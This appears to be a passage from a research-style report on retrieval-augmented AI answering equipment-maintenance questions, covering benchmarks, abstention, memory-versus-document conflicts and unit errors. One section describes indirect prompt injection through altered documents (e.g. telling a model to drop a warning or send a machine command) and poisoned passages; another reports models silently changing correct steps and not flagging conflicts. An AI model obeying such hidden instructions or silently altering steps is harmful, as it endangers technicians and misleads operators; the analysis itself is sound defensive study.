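Access to the documents raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on multiple-choice textbook questions and by 23 points on industrial papers, but it cut errors by a little under half in both cases. For equipment, the errors that remain probably matter more than the gain. GPT-4o with the textbook still got about 12% of questions wrong, compared with 26% for the industrial papers.

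### How much models know and how often they guess

Most of the models in these comparisons are old or small, and the strongest models can now answer far more from memory. *AA-Omniscience* tests each model on 6,000 difficult closed-book questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. A model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so abstaining counts as zero. Even the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025.

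By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the highest accuracy in the same Artificial Analysis listing, at 68%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy in November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis has revised the benchmark since launch, so the comparison with 2025 is approximate, but the improvement is much too large for the revisions to explain.

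Models differ more in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining than in how many questions they can answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures this tendency as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest. At high or maximum effort settings, this share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

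This matters under the earlier penalties of 20 points for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and score of 46 imply that it was wrong on about 22% of questions and abstained on about 10%, for an expected loss of 0.22 × 20 + 0.10 × 1, or 4.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and guess share of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of questions, wrong on just under 5% and abstained on 37%, for an expected loss of about 1.3. Gemini 4 Carbon would therefore be much safer to consult despite its lower accuracy, although a system that never answered would lose slightly less, at 1.0.

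Retrieval also has to be more accurate to improve on a model with a stronger memory, but none of the comparisons above tested a leading late-2026 model both with and without documentation. A correct answer to a hard *AA-Omniscience* question is weak evidence that a model knows the torque for a fitting on a particular pump. Its accuracy on such values without documentation could be far below 68%.

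### How the design of a test changes the result

#### Questions written from the documents

When someone writes a question from a passage, the answer is certain to be in the collection, which isn't guaranteed for a technician's question. In the formula for when documentation beats memory, this raises s, the chance that the retrieved text is sufficient, close to the highest value the search can reach. The question's wording also tends to match the passage's. In the truck test, one synthetic report reads "cab does not raise" and the manual's entry is "Cab Will Not Raise". An embedding search is very likely to match the two, which is one reason to be cautious about the test's 86.3%.

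The medical results show how much this can distort an average. One of the five sets, PubMedQA, asks yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, and the collection contains the abstracts that answer them. GPT-4o improved from 57.2% to 78.3% on this set but gained an average of only about 1 point on the other four, so PubMedQA accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall improvement.

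Even on PubMedQA, finding the right document may not account for all of the gain in accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% from memory, hardly better than picking one of three answers at random, and 68.5% with medical text. But it also reached 57.4% when Li and Zhu limited the search to the non-medical part of the collection, which is unlikely to contain many of the answers. Perhaps any retrieved text made GPT-3.5 answer "maybe" less often. If so, a different prompt might have produced much of the gain without documents.

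Some tests have the opposite bias. The army manual and the manufacturing textbook are public, so models have probably seen parts of them in training. Lukens and colleagues raise this point and note that a proprietary manual might give different results. Memory should be weaker for a manual that only the manufacturer's customers can read, so retrieval should help more.

#### Weak baselines

A RAG system can appear to help a great deal if the model without documents scores poorly for some other reason. With no special instructions, GPT-4o scored only 7.0% on the textbook's multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would normally do better, so the score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its knowledge. Asking the same model to reason step by step, still without the book, raised the score to 78.6%. The gain from retrieval is 9 points over that score, but would appear to be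 81 points if measured from the original 7.0%.

Even the 9-point difference may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Li and colleagues gave their RAG versions a prompt that the baselines didn't get. It set out the answer format and told GPT-4o to act as a manufacturing expert. The retrieved text also covered only about 38% of the claims in the reference answers to the multiple-choice questions, yet GPT-4o scored 87.6%, so it must have relied a good deal on memory and reasoning. To isolate the effect of the documents, the two conditions should differ only in the passages.

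#### Models as graders

The truck test is unusually informative because its answers were both graded by a model and checked against a known right answer. GPT-3.5 scored higher against the known answer with the list alone (69.6%) than with any RAG version (at most 64.3%). But the grader, also GPT-3.5, scored the list alone at 86.3% and the best RAG version at 89.3%, so its results alone would suggest that retrieval helped.

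The grader seems to have accepted near misses, which are wrong answers for fault codes. Its instructions used the example of front brakes and rear brakes that do not apply, two faults with nearly identical names. It was even more lenient in the free-text test, where it marked at least one suggestion correct for 98 to 99.7% of reports in every condition. A stronger grader would probably do better, but this leniency is a good reason to check numbers and codes with an exact comparison.

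Graders can also reward answers for matching the retrieved text rather than for being true. In *FAB-Bench*, an answer earns the top marks for factuality when all its claims match the retrieved context, even if that context is out of date. Across the models and context lengths, the correlation between any two of the six qualities scored was at least 0.90, so the scores contain much less information than six independent ones would.

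*MRAG* contradicts itself about its longer answers, which GPT-4 compared in pairs. Li and Zhu write that retrieval improved the answers' medical knowledge, but their published ratings show GPT-4o's knowledge rating falling from 1,062 to 696 when it had documents. Either the text or the ratings must be wrong. The multiple-choice results are safer to use because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

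#### Averages that hide dangerous errors

One *FAB-Bench* question is about the settings used in pulsed atomic layer etching, a method of removing material from a chip in extremely thin layers. The correct bias voltage is 600 to 1,200 volts, but the retrieved text also describes a continuous version that runs at 60 to 100 volts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right range, while Qwen-Plus gave 50 to 150 volts and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 10 to 50. Both wrong answers also incorrectly described the pulsed process as using lower voltages than the continuous one.

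At the same context length, Qwen-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.79 and 0.77 over the whole test. A reader couldn't tell from those averages that either model might be wrong by a factor of ten or more on a setting. On this question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for its use of the context but 0.17 for factuality. The equivalent mistake on a machine with several operating modes would be applying one mode's limit to another, and the answer could look well sourced.

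The scoring method for the textbook questions can hide the same kind of error inside a single answer. GPT-4 splits the answer and the reference into claims and calculates

score = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports and R is the share of the reference's claims that the answer includes. Suppose the reference and the answer each contain ten claims and nine match. P and R are both 0.9, and so is the score. The missing claim might be the colour of a knob or the voltage. A score for equipment needs some way to weight the voltage more heavily, or to fail the answer outright.

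None of these equipment comparisons weights errors by the damage they could cause or gives credit for abstaining instead of guessing. An accuracy of 86.7% on the robot questions means that 8 of 60 answers were wrong, but those errors could be harmless omissions or instructions that put someone's hand within reach of a moving robot arm.

#### Small samples

Even if the robot questions were a fair sample of what trainees ask, 52 correct out of 60 would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 76 to 93%. Singh and colleagues also picked the best of 24 set-ups on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. The top score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck, so the set-up's accuracy on new questions is likely to be lower.

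They then asked 11 experts to compare the two best set-ups on ten questions. The experts preferred the keyword version in 41% of comparisons and the semantic version in 26%, and the rest were ties. These preferences help in choosing between the two but don't establish whether the answers were correct, because an expert can prefer the better of two wrong answers.

### Which questions gain the most

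Retrieval helps most when the answer is in one particular document that the model is unlikely to remember. *AutoRAGBench* includes 1,000 questions about specific research papers, which are its closest equivalent to a manual lookup. The five small models averaged 18.5 points on these questions from memory and 40.6 with simple keyword search. Each question identifies its paper, so the search only has to find the right part of it. A technician can narrow the search similarly if they know the machine's model number. The stronger baseline reached 43.6, so most of the benefit came from simply having the right document.

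Documents improve accuracy little on questions about widely taught knowledge. GPT-4o's score went from 93.1% without documents to 92.5% with them on one set of medical exam questions, and from 76.2% to 75.8% on another. Both changes are within the normal variation between runs. The gain on the textbook's review questions was about 5 points, though the different prompts may explain part of that. Why an overtightened bearing runs hot is probably also a question about widely taught knowledge. The manual may still be worth citing so that the technician can check the answer, but it is unlikely to change the answer much.

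Documents may or may not help with calculations. They can supply a constant or formula the model needs, but they don't improve its arithmetic. In one of the textbook problems, GPT-4o failed when working from memory, without access to the table it needed, and a plain text RAG system also failed. The version that had converted tables into text solved the problem. For a maintenance calculation that uses a manufacturer's correction factor, finding the factor is likely to be the hard part.

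Accuracy fell where the retrieved passages gave the model more ways to go wrong, which seems to have happened when GPT-3.5 already had the full list of truck malfunctions and when the textbook system retrieved images. Weaker models are also more vulnerable. On MedQA, a question set based on US medical licensing exams, GPT-4o gained 2.8 points from retrieval and GPT-3.5 gained 5.8. MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, two older models that someone might choose because they were built for medicine, lost about 2 points each.

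Documentation can greatly improve a model's score on questions that need facts from several documents, but the score can still be low. On MuSiQue, where each question combines two to four simpler ones, the small models in Zhang and colleagues' test scored 8.6 points from memory, 23.9 with the stronger baseline and 32.9 with the best agent-built system. Larger models would score higher, but a maintenance job that draws on dozens of manual sections is more like these questions than a single torque lookup is. Documentation could nearly triple a model's score on such a job and still leave most of its answers wrong.

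## When the retrieved text and the model's memory disagree

A model that reads a retrieved passage still retains what it learned in training, and the two can disagree. The model may then give a wrong answer even though the passage is correct, because it keeps a familiar value from memory. It may also follow a wrong passage when its memory was correct.

Suppose an air compressor's tank has a pressure limit of 10 bar (all figures here are invented). From memory alone, the model correctly answers 10. But when the search returns a page about a larger compressor with a limit of 16 bar, the model answers 16. A technician who sets the pressure switch to that value exceeds the tank's limit by 60%. The model could make the opposite error with a rarer version whose thinner tank has a limit of 8 bar. The search finds the right page, but the model answers 10 because most compressors in its training data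 have that limit. That answer is 25% too high, and it may come with a citation to the correct page.

### How often models adopt an altered value

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a page that answers it. The 249 drug questions are the closest to equipment limits, since every answer is a number of milligrams. Six models answered each question from memory and then with the page. GPT-4o got about one drug question in seven wrong even when the page gave the correct dose.

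The researchers then altered the answers in the pages. They multiplied doses, records and numbers from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and shifted years by up to a century. They replaced names and places with alternatives that ranged from believable to comical.

When GPT-4o's memory was correct and the page was wrong, it gave the page's value 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so least often, at 31%. When only the page was correct, the six models kept their wrong answers 4 to 7% of the time. A second table in the paper lists GPT-4o's rate of following wrong text as 30%. Every error rate in that table is half the corresponding rate in the first table, probably because the rates are shares of all test cases, only half of which had wrong text.

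Models accepted large alterations to the retrieved text less often than small ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original page gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted the page's value when the page gave 30 mg or 45 mg, which is 50% too high, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 3 mg or 300 mg. A nurse would probably notice the tenfold overdose too.

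Confidence in its own answer gave a model only limited protection against adopting the page's value. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer from memory. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of adopting the page's value fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain. At that rate, a model certain of its answer would adopt the page's value only 10 to 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

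### Wrong text and newer models

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote the results to support a believable wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given the altered results.

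Stronger models did better, but not by enough to rely on them. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still gave up correct answers in 33 to 40% of cases on a smaller set of the questions. Believability mattered here too, since the 14 models adopted unrelated values in the altered results, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, only 13% of the time.

How often a model follows wrong text also depends on how that text is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares an older experiment, which only swapped names in a passage, with another that used fluent text written to support the false answer. Models kept their memory 47% of the time in the first and followed the text 96% of the time in the second. A page from the wrong manual is fluent and internally consistent, so I expect results closer to the second.

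*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* changed one important tool result in each run and left the later ones unaltered. The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. So an agent can often recover from a wrong result if it finds other evidence, but that may not help with a pressure limit that appears in only one place in the manual.

### Correct text and stubborn memory

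*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested agents on 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, a simulated tool returned a value that differed from what a model would probably remember, and the correct response was to report the tool's value. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool but failed to use its result in only 0.7 to 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, did so in 11% and 30% of tasks.

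These rates may be low partly because Soni's prompt for the finance tasks told the models to treat the tool's result as the truth, even if it contradicted their training. Finance was still the worst domain. Under a stricter automatic check, the median rate of ignored results among the 17 models was 12% in finance, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity, possibly because models remember plausible share prices and use them instead of the tool's figure. The same could happen with pressure limits.

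Much more often, in 12 to 29% of tasks, the models did not call the tool at all, although this count includes refusals and malformed calls. If an agent doesn't search the manual, it has no text to correct its memory with. Software that always runs the search before the model answers would prevent this.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 real facts that had changed after the models were trained, including 62 from US drug labels. The models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they relied on the short extracts in the search results, and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. Some of those errors may have come from outdated extracts rather than memory. A smaller test of 50 outdated claims about sport helps to separate these two causes. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the right page itself and none when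 the page was already in its prompt. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

Walters and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at each layer. When Qwen3-8B answered a question about a footballer's transfer incorrectly, the new club ranked highest in some of the later layers, but the old club ranked above it in the last few. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change the answer. The prompt also contained a line naming the old club, so memory wasn't the only thing competing with the page.

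Sometimes a model interprets a limit correctly and then applies it too widely. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gives an example involving the painkiller tramadol and a rule for patients whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min. The patient's was 52. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted this and correctly concluded that the rule did not apply, but a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys then led it to answer as if the rule did. The equivalent mistake with equipment would be to apply a pressure limit at a low temperature when it holds only above a higher one.

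Stronger models can be worse than weaker ones at reporting text that conflicts with their beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of faithful summaries was 32 percentage points lower when the document contradicted the model's beliefs. The gap was 7 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 26 for the larger one. Many of the contradicting claims were false or harmful, so refusing to repeat them was often reasonable. But a correct maintenance step can also look unsafe, for instance if it requires running a machine with a guard open. If a model changes that step without saying so, the technician has no reason to check it.

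### Which error is commoner

Models follow wrong text much more often than they reject correct text, given the same number of chances to do each. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested for both errors on the same 542 factual questions. Four small models kept a correct answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5 to 17% of cases, and followed a correct result in 86 to 93%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 21% and 96%. Results for newer models from Yang and colleagues and from Soni point the same way, although those studies used different questions.

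The opportunities are not equal in practice, however. Let w be the share of disagreements in which the text is wrong and the memory is right, and assume that the text is right and the memory wrong in the rest. With GPT-4o's rates from *ClashEval*, following wrong text causes more errors than keeping a wrong memory if

w × 0.608 > (1 − w) × 0.041

which is true when w is above about 6%. For obscure values in a well-kept manual, memory will usually be the source at fault, so w could easily be lower than that. If the search often returns pages for neighbouring models, w will be much higher. The evidence therefore doesn't show which error is commoner in maintenance work, and the answer probably depends more on the manual and the search than on the model.

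### Teaching a model to defer

Developers can train a model to rely more on the text or more on its memory. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), training on answers that a model already knows strengthens its reliance on memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a training set of passages with substituted facts, built to teach models to follow the text over their memory. But a model trained to accept substituted facts also learns to accept wrong ones. Prompts involve the same trade-off. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the page less when asked to use its own judgement than when told to rely strictly on the page.

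Always following the retrieved text can still be the better policy. If the text is wrong in a share w of disagreements, a model that always follows it is wrong in that same share, while GPT-4o is wrong in 0.608w + 0.041(1 − w), leaving aside answers that match neither source. Always following the text does better when w is below about 9.5%. At w = 5%, it gives a wrong answer in 5% of disagreements, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o, but at w = 20% it does so in 20%, compared with about 15%. For a good manual with a reliable search, it therefore makes sense to tell the model to follow the text and to focus on reducing how often the retrieved text is wrong.

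### Letting the model compare both sources

A system can compare the two sources case by case instead of always favouring one. Wu and colleagues had the model answer once from memory and once with the page, then used the answer to which it gave the higher probability. Models nearly always give high probabilities to answers they copy from a page, so a refined version ranked each answer's probability against those of the model's other answers from the same type of source. For example, an answer from memory that ranks above 90% of the model's other answers from memory would beat an answer from the page that ranks above only 40% of its other answers from pages.

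Varlamov and colleagues tried prompts and fine-tuning, which here meant further training on examples with both correct and incorrect tool results. Yang and colleagues prompted agents to compare a result with their prior knowledge, or to verify a conflicting result with further tool calls. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with a plus sign for an improvement.

| Method | Model | Resisting wrong text | Using correct text | Source |
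|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers by confidence | GPT-4o | +39 | −13 | Wu and colleagues |
| Warning that the tool may be wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | +13 | −7 | Varlamov and colleagues |
| Asking which source is likelier to be right | Llama 3.1 8B | +32 | −9 | Varlamov and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 2 9B | +17 | +6 | Varlamov and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | +42 | −28 | Varlamov and colleagues |
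| Comparing with prior knowledge | Six models, web search | +8 | −3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Verifying with more tool calls | Six models, web search | +5 | 0 | Yang and colleagues |

(The GPT-4o row doubles the published changes, to express them as shares of the cases in which each error was possible.)

Most methods that made models less likely to accept wrong text also made them less likely to accept correct text. Fine-tuning improved how Gemma handled both, but it made Mistral less likely to accept tool output in general. A team would need to test fine-tuning on its own model before relying on it. Verification did not reduce accuracy when the search results were correct, but when the results were altered, the agents still adopted the wrong answer 70% of the time. A further search may have returned the same wrong value.

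Other studies also found uneven gains. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), misleading text cut one model's accuracy from 92.8% to 36.0%. Methods that compared the text with the model's memory often recovered some of the loss, but several lowered accuracy on questions where the text was right. The method proposed in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) raised accuracy from 15% to 62% on questions paired with common misconceptions. But all the text in that test was misleading, so a system that ignored it might also have scored well.

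If the retrieved page gives a pressure limit of 16 bar and the model's memory gives 10, the answer could report both figures and suggest that someone check the equipment's model number. Models rarely do this unprompted. Varlamov and colleagues had people read 120 answers given after a wrong tool result, and none of the answers mentioned the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found warnings in only 4% of the answers that adopted an altered search or calculation result. Yet a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 59% of the search runs in which it went on to give the altered answer.

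### Altered documents and hidden instructions

An attacker can mislead a RAG system without access to the model by changing something the system reads, such as a file in the manual collection, the search index or a website the agent consults. The search must then return the altered text. The experiments here mostly skip that step by giving the model the wrong text directly, so their results show what happens once altered text has reached the model.

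*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) altered up to three of the passages given to a small model. The model was scored as fooled in 0.4% of cases with no altered passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. This score seems to count more than repeating the false claim, because with three altered passages the model repeated the claim less often and abstained more. It repeated the false claim in 15% of cases when the alteration was a substituted name or figure, but in only 1% when it was an inserted negation. This is a concern for specification tables, where changing a single figure can be enough to mislead.

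In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also gave up correct answers more often as the share of wrong passages rose, and their wrong answers sounded more confident. Adding unaltered passages can help. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong value 38% of the time, down from 58%. But the extra documents also reduced how often Claude Opus used a correct page, from 90% to 78%.

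The other defences that researchers measured were weak. Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results as low-reliability, which reduced their adoption from 75% to 70%. Training three models to prefer answers that resisted altered results lowered adoption by at most 5 points. It seems safer to control who can edit the collection and to compare each file with the manufacturer's copy, since neither relies on the model to detect a believable wrong number.

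An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, such as to leave out a warning or send a command to a machine, which is known as indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the document and its operator's instructions in the same input and may treat text from the document as an instruction from the operator. The experiments above altered facts rather than adding instructions, so their success rates don't apply to this attack. Comparing the text with the model's memory is unlikely to help, because a hidden instruction need not contradict any fact stored there. For an agent connected to equipment, restricting which commands it can send and requiring a person to approve the dangerous ones is more dependable, because this limits the damage even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

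## When the documentation does not contain the answer

A manual search can return text that is neither wrong nor outdated and still lacks the answer. The best response depends on why the answer is missing. Suppose a technician asks for the pressure at which a compressor restarts:

| What happened | What the model receives | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The manual does not give the restart pressure | Pages on related settings | Abstain and suggest asking the manufacturer |
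| The manual gives it, but the search missed the page | Pages on related settings | Search again |
| The page is cut off or garbled | Half a table, or a number without its decimal point | Open the original page |
| The search tool failed | An error message, or an empty result marked as successful | Report the failure and try again |

When a value is missing from the retrieved text, that text alone doesn't show whether the manual omits the value or the search missed the page, so the model can't use it to choose between abstaining and searching again.

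### Undocumented, missed and unreadable answers

Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested cases where the search missed the answer or the manual didn't contain it, using ship equipment manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. They wrote a question about each of 25 sets of failure symptoms and worded it in several ways. The search returned four passages per question. When a question used the manual's own terms, the right passage was among the four 41% of the time, and it never appeared for 5 of the 25 questions. With looser synonyms, it was among the four only 19% of the time and never appeared for 7 questions.

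The researchers then read the answers of Qwen, the best of the three small models they tested. Only 8% were wrong when the question used the manual's terms and named the right document. That is surprisingly low for such a poor search, but the researchers counted incomplete answers separately, and passages on similar faults probably helped. The share of wrong answers rose to 36% when the question lacked either the right terms or the document's name, and to more than half when it lacked both.

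When the collection did not contain the procedure, 52 to 72% of the answers were wrong. Rossi and colleagues consider the others useful as first suggestions for an operator who has to react quickly, but the operator can't tell which ones those are. With the earlier penalty of 20 points for a wrong answer, answers that are wrong 52% of the time lose at least 10.4 points each on average, compared with 1 point for an abstention.

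Incorrectly converted text can be harder to notice than missing text. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted a 780-page government finance report from PDF to text. In one table, an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100 because the software put the decimal point in the cell below. Errors this large affected only 0.09% of the rows with numbers, but they clustered in a few tables. A pressure of 11.00 bar could become 1100 in the same way, and a model that copied it exactly would be wrong by a factor of 100.

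Passages can also lose their units. In the finance report, the heading that gives a number's unit is typically 13 lines above it, and the report uses two units that differ by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues split the text into passages of 2,000 characters, 18% of the passages with numbers had no unit. Repeating the headings in each passage reduced this to 0.3%, but 29% still had no year, because some tables give the year once and then run for many pages. Repeating table headings helps only if the software can find them.

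### Measuring whether text is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely applicable definition of sufficient text. Retrieved text is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a connection that the text doesn't state. Contradictory text is insufficient unless it also resolves the contradiction.

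In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train to Marseille. Similarly, a page with pressure limits for two versions of a compressor is insufficient if nothing shows which version the technician has.

The answer A′ has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be correct. This makes it possible to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient without knowing the right answer, which is never available when a system is in use. But a page with a wrong pressure limit can also pass the test.

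People used this definition to label 115 question-and-text pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels when given one worked example. Joren and colleagues then tested five models on the same 115 questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. The last column shows their results with the penalties of 20 and 1 applied.

| Model | Text | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
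| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Sufficient | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 3.5 |
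| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Insufficient | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 7.5 |

Only Claude, and only when given sufficient text, did better than a system that never answers, which would lose 1.0. These models date from 2024, and a single answer shifts a score by almost 2 points, so the ranking means little. The errors models made even with sufficient text matter more, because a better search can't remove them.

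On larger question sets, leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the text they were given was insufficient. This rate, a2 in the earlier formula for when documentation beats memory, is probably lower for equipment specifications, so abstaining may be less wasteful than these results suggest. Some of the test questions had yes or no answers, and the models already knew the answers to many others, but a model is much less likely to guess a torque value correctly.

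### Why related text can be worse than none

Retrieved text made models less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. They attribute the increase to the model's confidence, which any related text seems to raise. But the second figure covers only questions for which the text was insufficient, and those may be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

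Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested the effect more directly. They asked five models multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, with an option for not having enough information. Some pages named only a broader family of diseases. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the expected answer was Klebsiella pneumonia, but the page mentioned only pneumonia. All five models chose a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

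The researchers also took 130 pages that did name the disease and edited each in two ways. One version left out every sentence that named it, and the other replaced its name with the name of the family. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences removed, and answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. The pages were otherwise the same, so the family name must have caused the difference.

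For equipment, the closest equivalent is a page about a pump series when the question is about one model in it. Product families are often small, which probably makes the problem worse. In the medical test, abstention fell by about 17 to 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases and by 6.5 points for larger ones, perhaps because a short list of candidates makes a question look easier to answer.

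This does not quite prove that related text is worse than none. The three models abstained 14.7 points more often with a family-only page than with no page. A page about the drug that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points. In a second test, on which species eat or live on each other, family-only pages lowered abstention slightly compared with no page. Only 22 to 28% of the models' answers in that test were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five species.

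### Choosing when to abstain

The simplest method is to tell the model to abstain when the text lacks the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this rule on three small models. When the passages did not contain the answer, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the questions in one set without the rule and 1% with it. The other two models also answered at most 1% with the rule. But when one passage supported a plausible wrong answer, the three models answered 41.6% of questions on average despite the rule. The rule therefore works when a search finds nothing useful, but much less well when the search finds the page for the wrong machine.

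Even when the passages were good, models answered fewer questions with the rule (79.3%) than without it (91.7%). Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 54.2% had been wrong. Abstaining on them was worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1/0.542, or about 1.8, times as much harm as an abstention, which is almost certainly true for a pressure limit.

A stricter method had the model answer again from memory and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the share of questions answered to 13.3% when the passage was misleading, but it also discarded half of the correct answers when the passage was good. If the penalty is 20 points for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the method gains 19 points for each wrong answer it avoids and loses 1 for each correct answer it discards. It is then worthwhile if passages are misleading for more than about 8% of questions. It may do little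 for obscure equipment values, though, because it accepts the passage's answer whenever the model has no confident answer from memory.

More specific instructions can also make models abstain when the page contains the answer. Rayeed and colleagues told models to abstain when a page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that contained the exact answer. The models' confidence was also a weak guide to whether their answers were correct. On the broad-category pages, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 59 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When answering from these pages, a 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 7-billion version.

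Joren and colleagues combined confidence with a separate judgement of whether the text was sufficient. Their method estimates the chance of a wrong answer with logistic regression, which has the form

P(wrong) = σ(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s)

where c is the model's confidence in its answer, s is 1 if a second model judges the text sufficient and 0 if not, and the constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past answers. The system abstains when P(wrong) is above a chosen threshold, which would be 5% at penalties of 20 and 1. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the accuracy of the answers given by up to about 10 points at some thresholds, but in one combination of model and question set it made no difference. Anyone using it for a manual would need past answers about similar equipment, checked by people, to fit the constants.

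Training a model to abstain is less predictable. Joren and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a training set with "I don't know" where the text was insufficient. On one set of questions, the trained Mistral 7B abstained less often than the original (2.2% compared with 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reported better results from training on versions of the same question with supporting text, conflicting text and no supporting text. Its models learned to abstain after a failed search without a measurable loss of accuracy on questions that had supporting text. Judging whether partly relevant text is enough to answer a question remained unsolved, and that is the harder problem when manuals are nearly identical.

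If the manual does contain the answer, searching again is better than abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one agent checks the retrieved text and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and requests a new search for it. The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. The questions came with documents meant to answer them, so the score doesn't show how reliably the system stops when no document has the answer.

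For a page that covers a whole product family, software could also look up the models in that family. Rayeed and colleagues tried this with a catalogue of diseases. When they supplied the right family, the catalogue's list included the answer 98.5% of the time, but when an AI model had to pick the family from the page, the list included it only 30% of the time. Equipment is easier to identify because a technician can usually read the exact model number from the machine.

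### When the search tool fails

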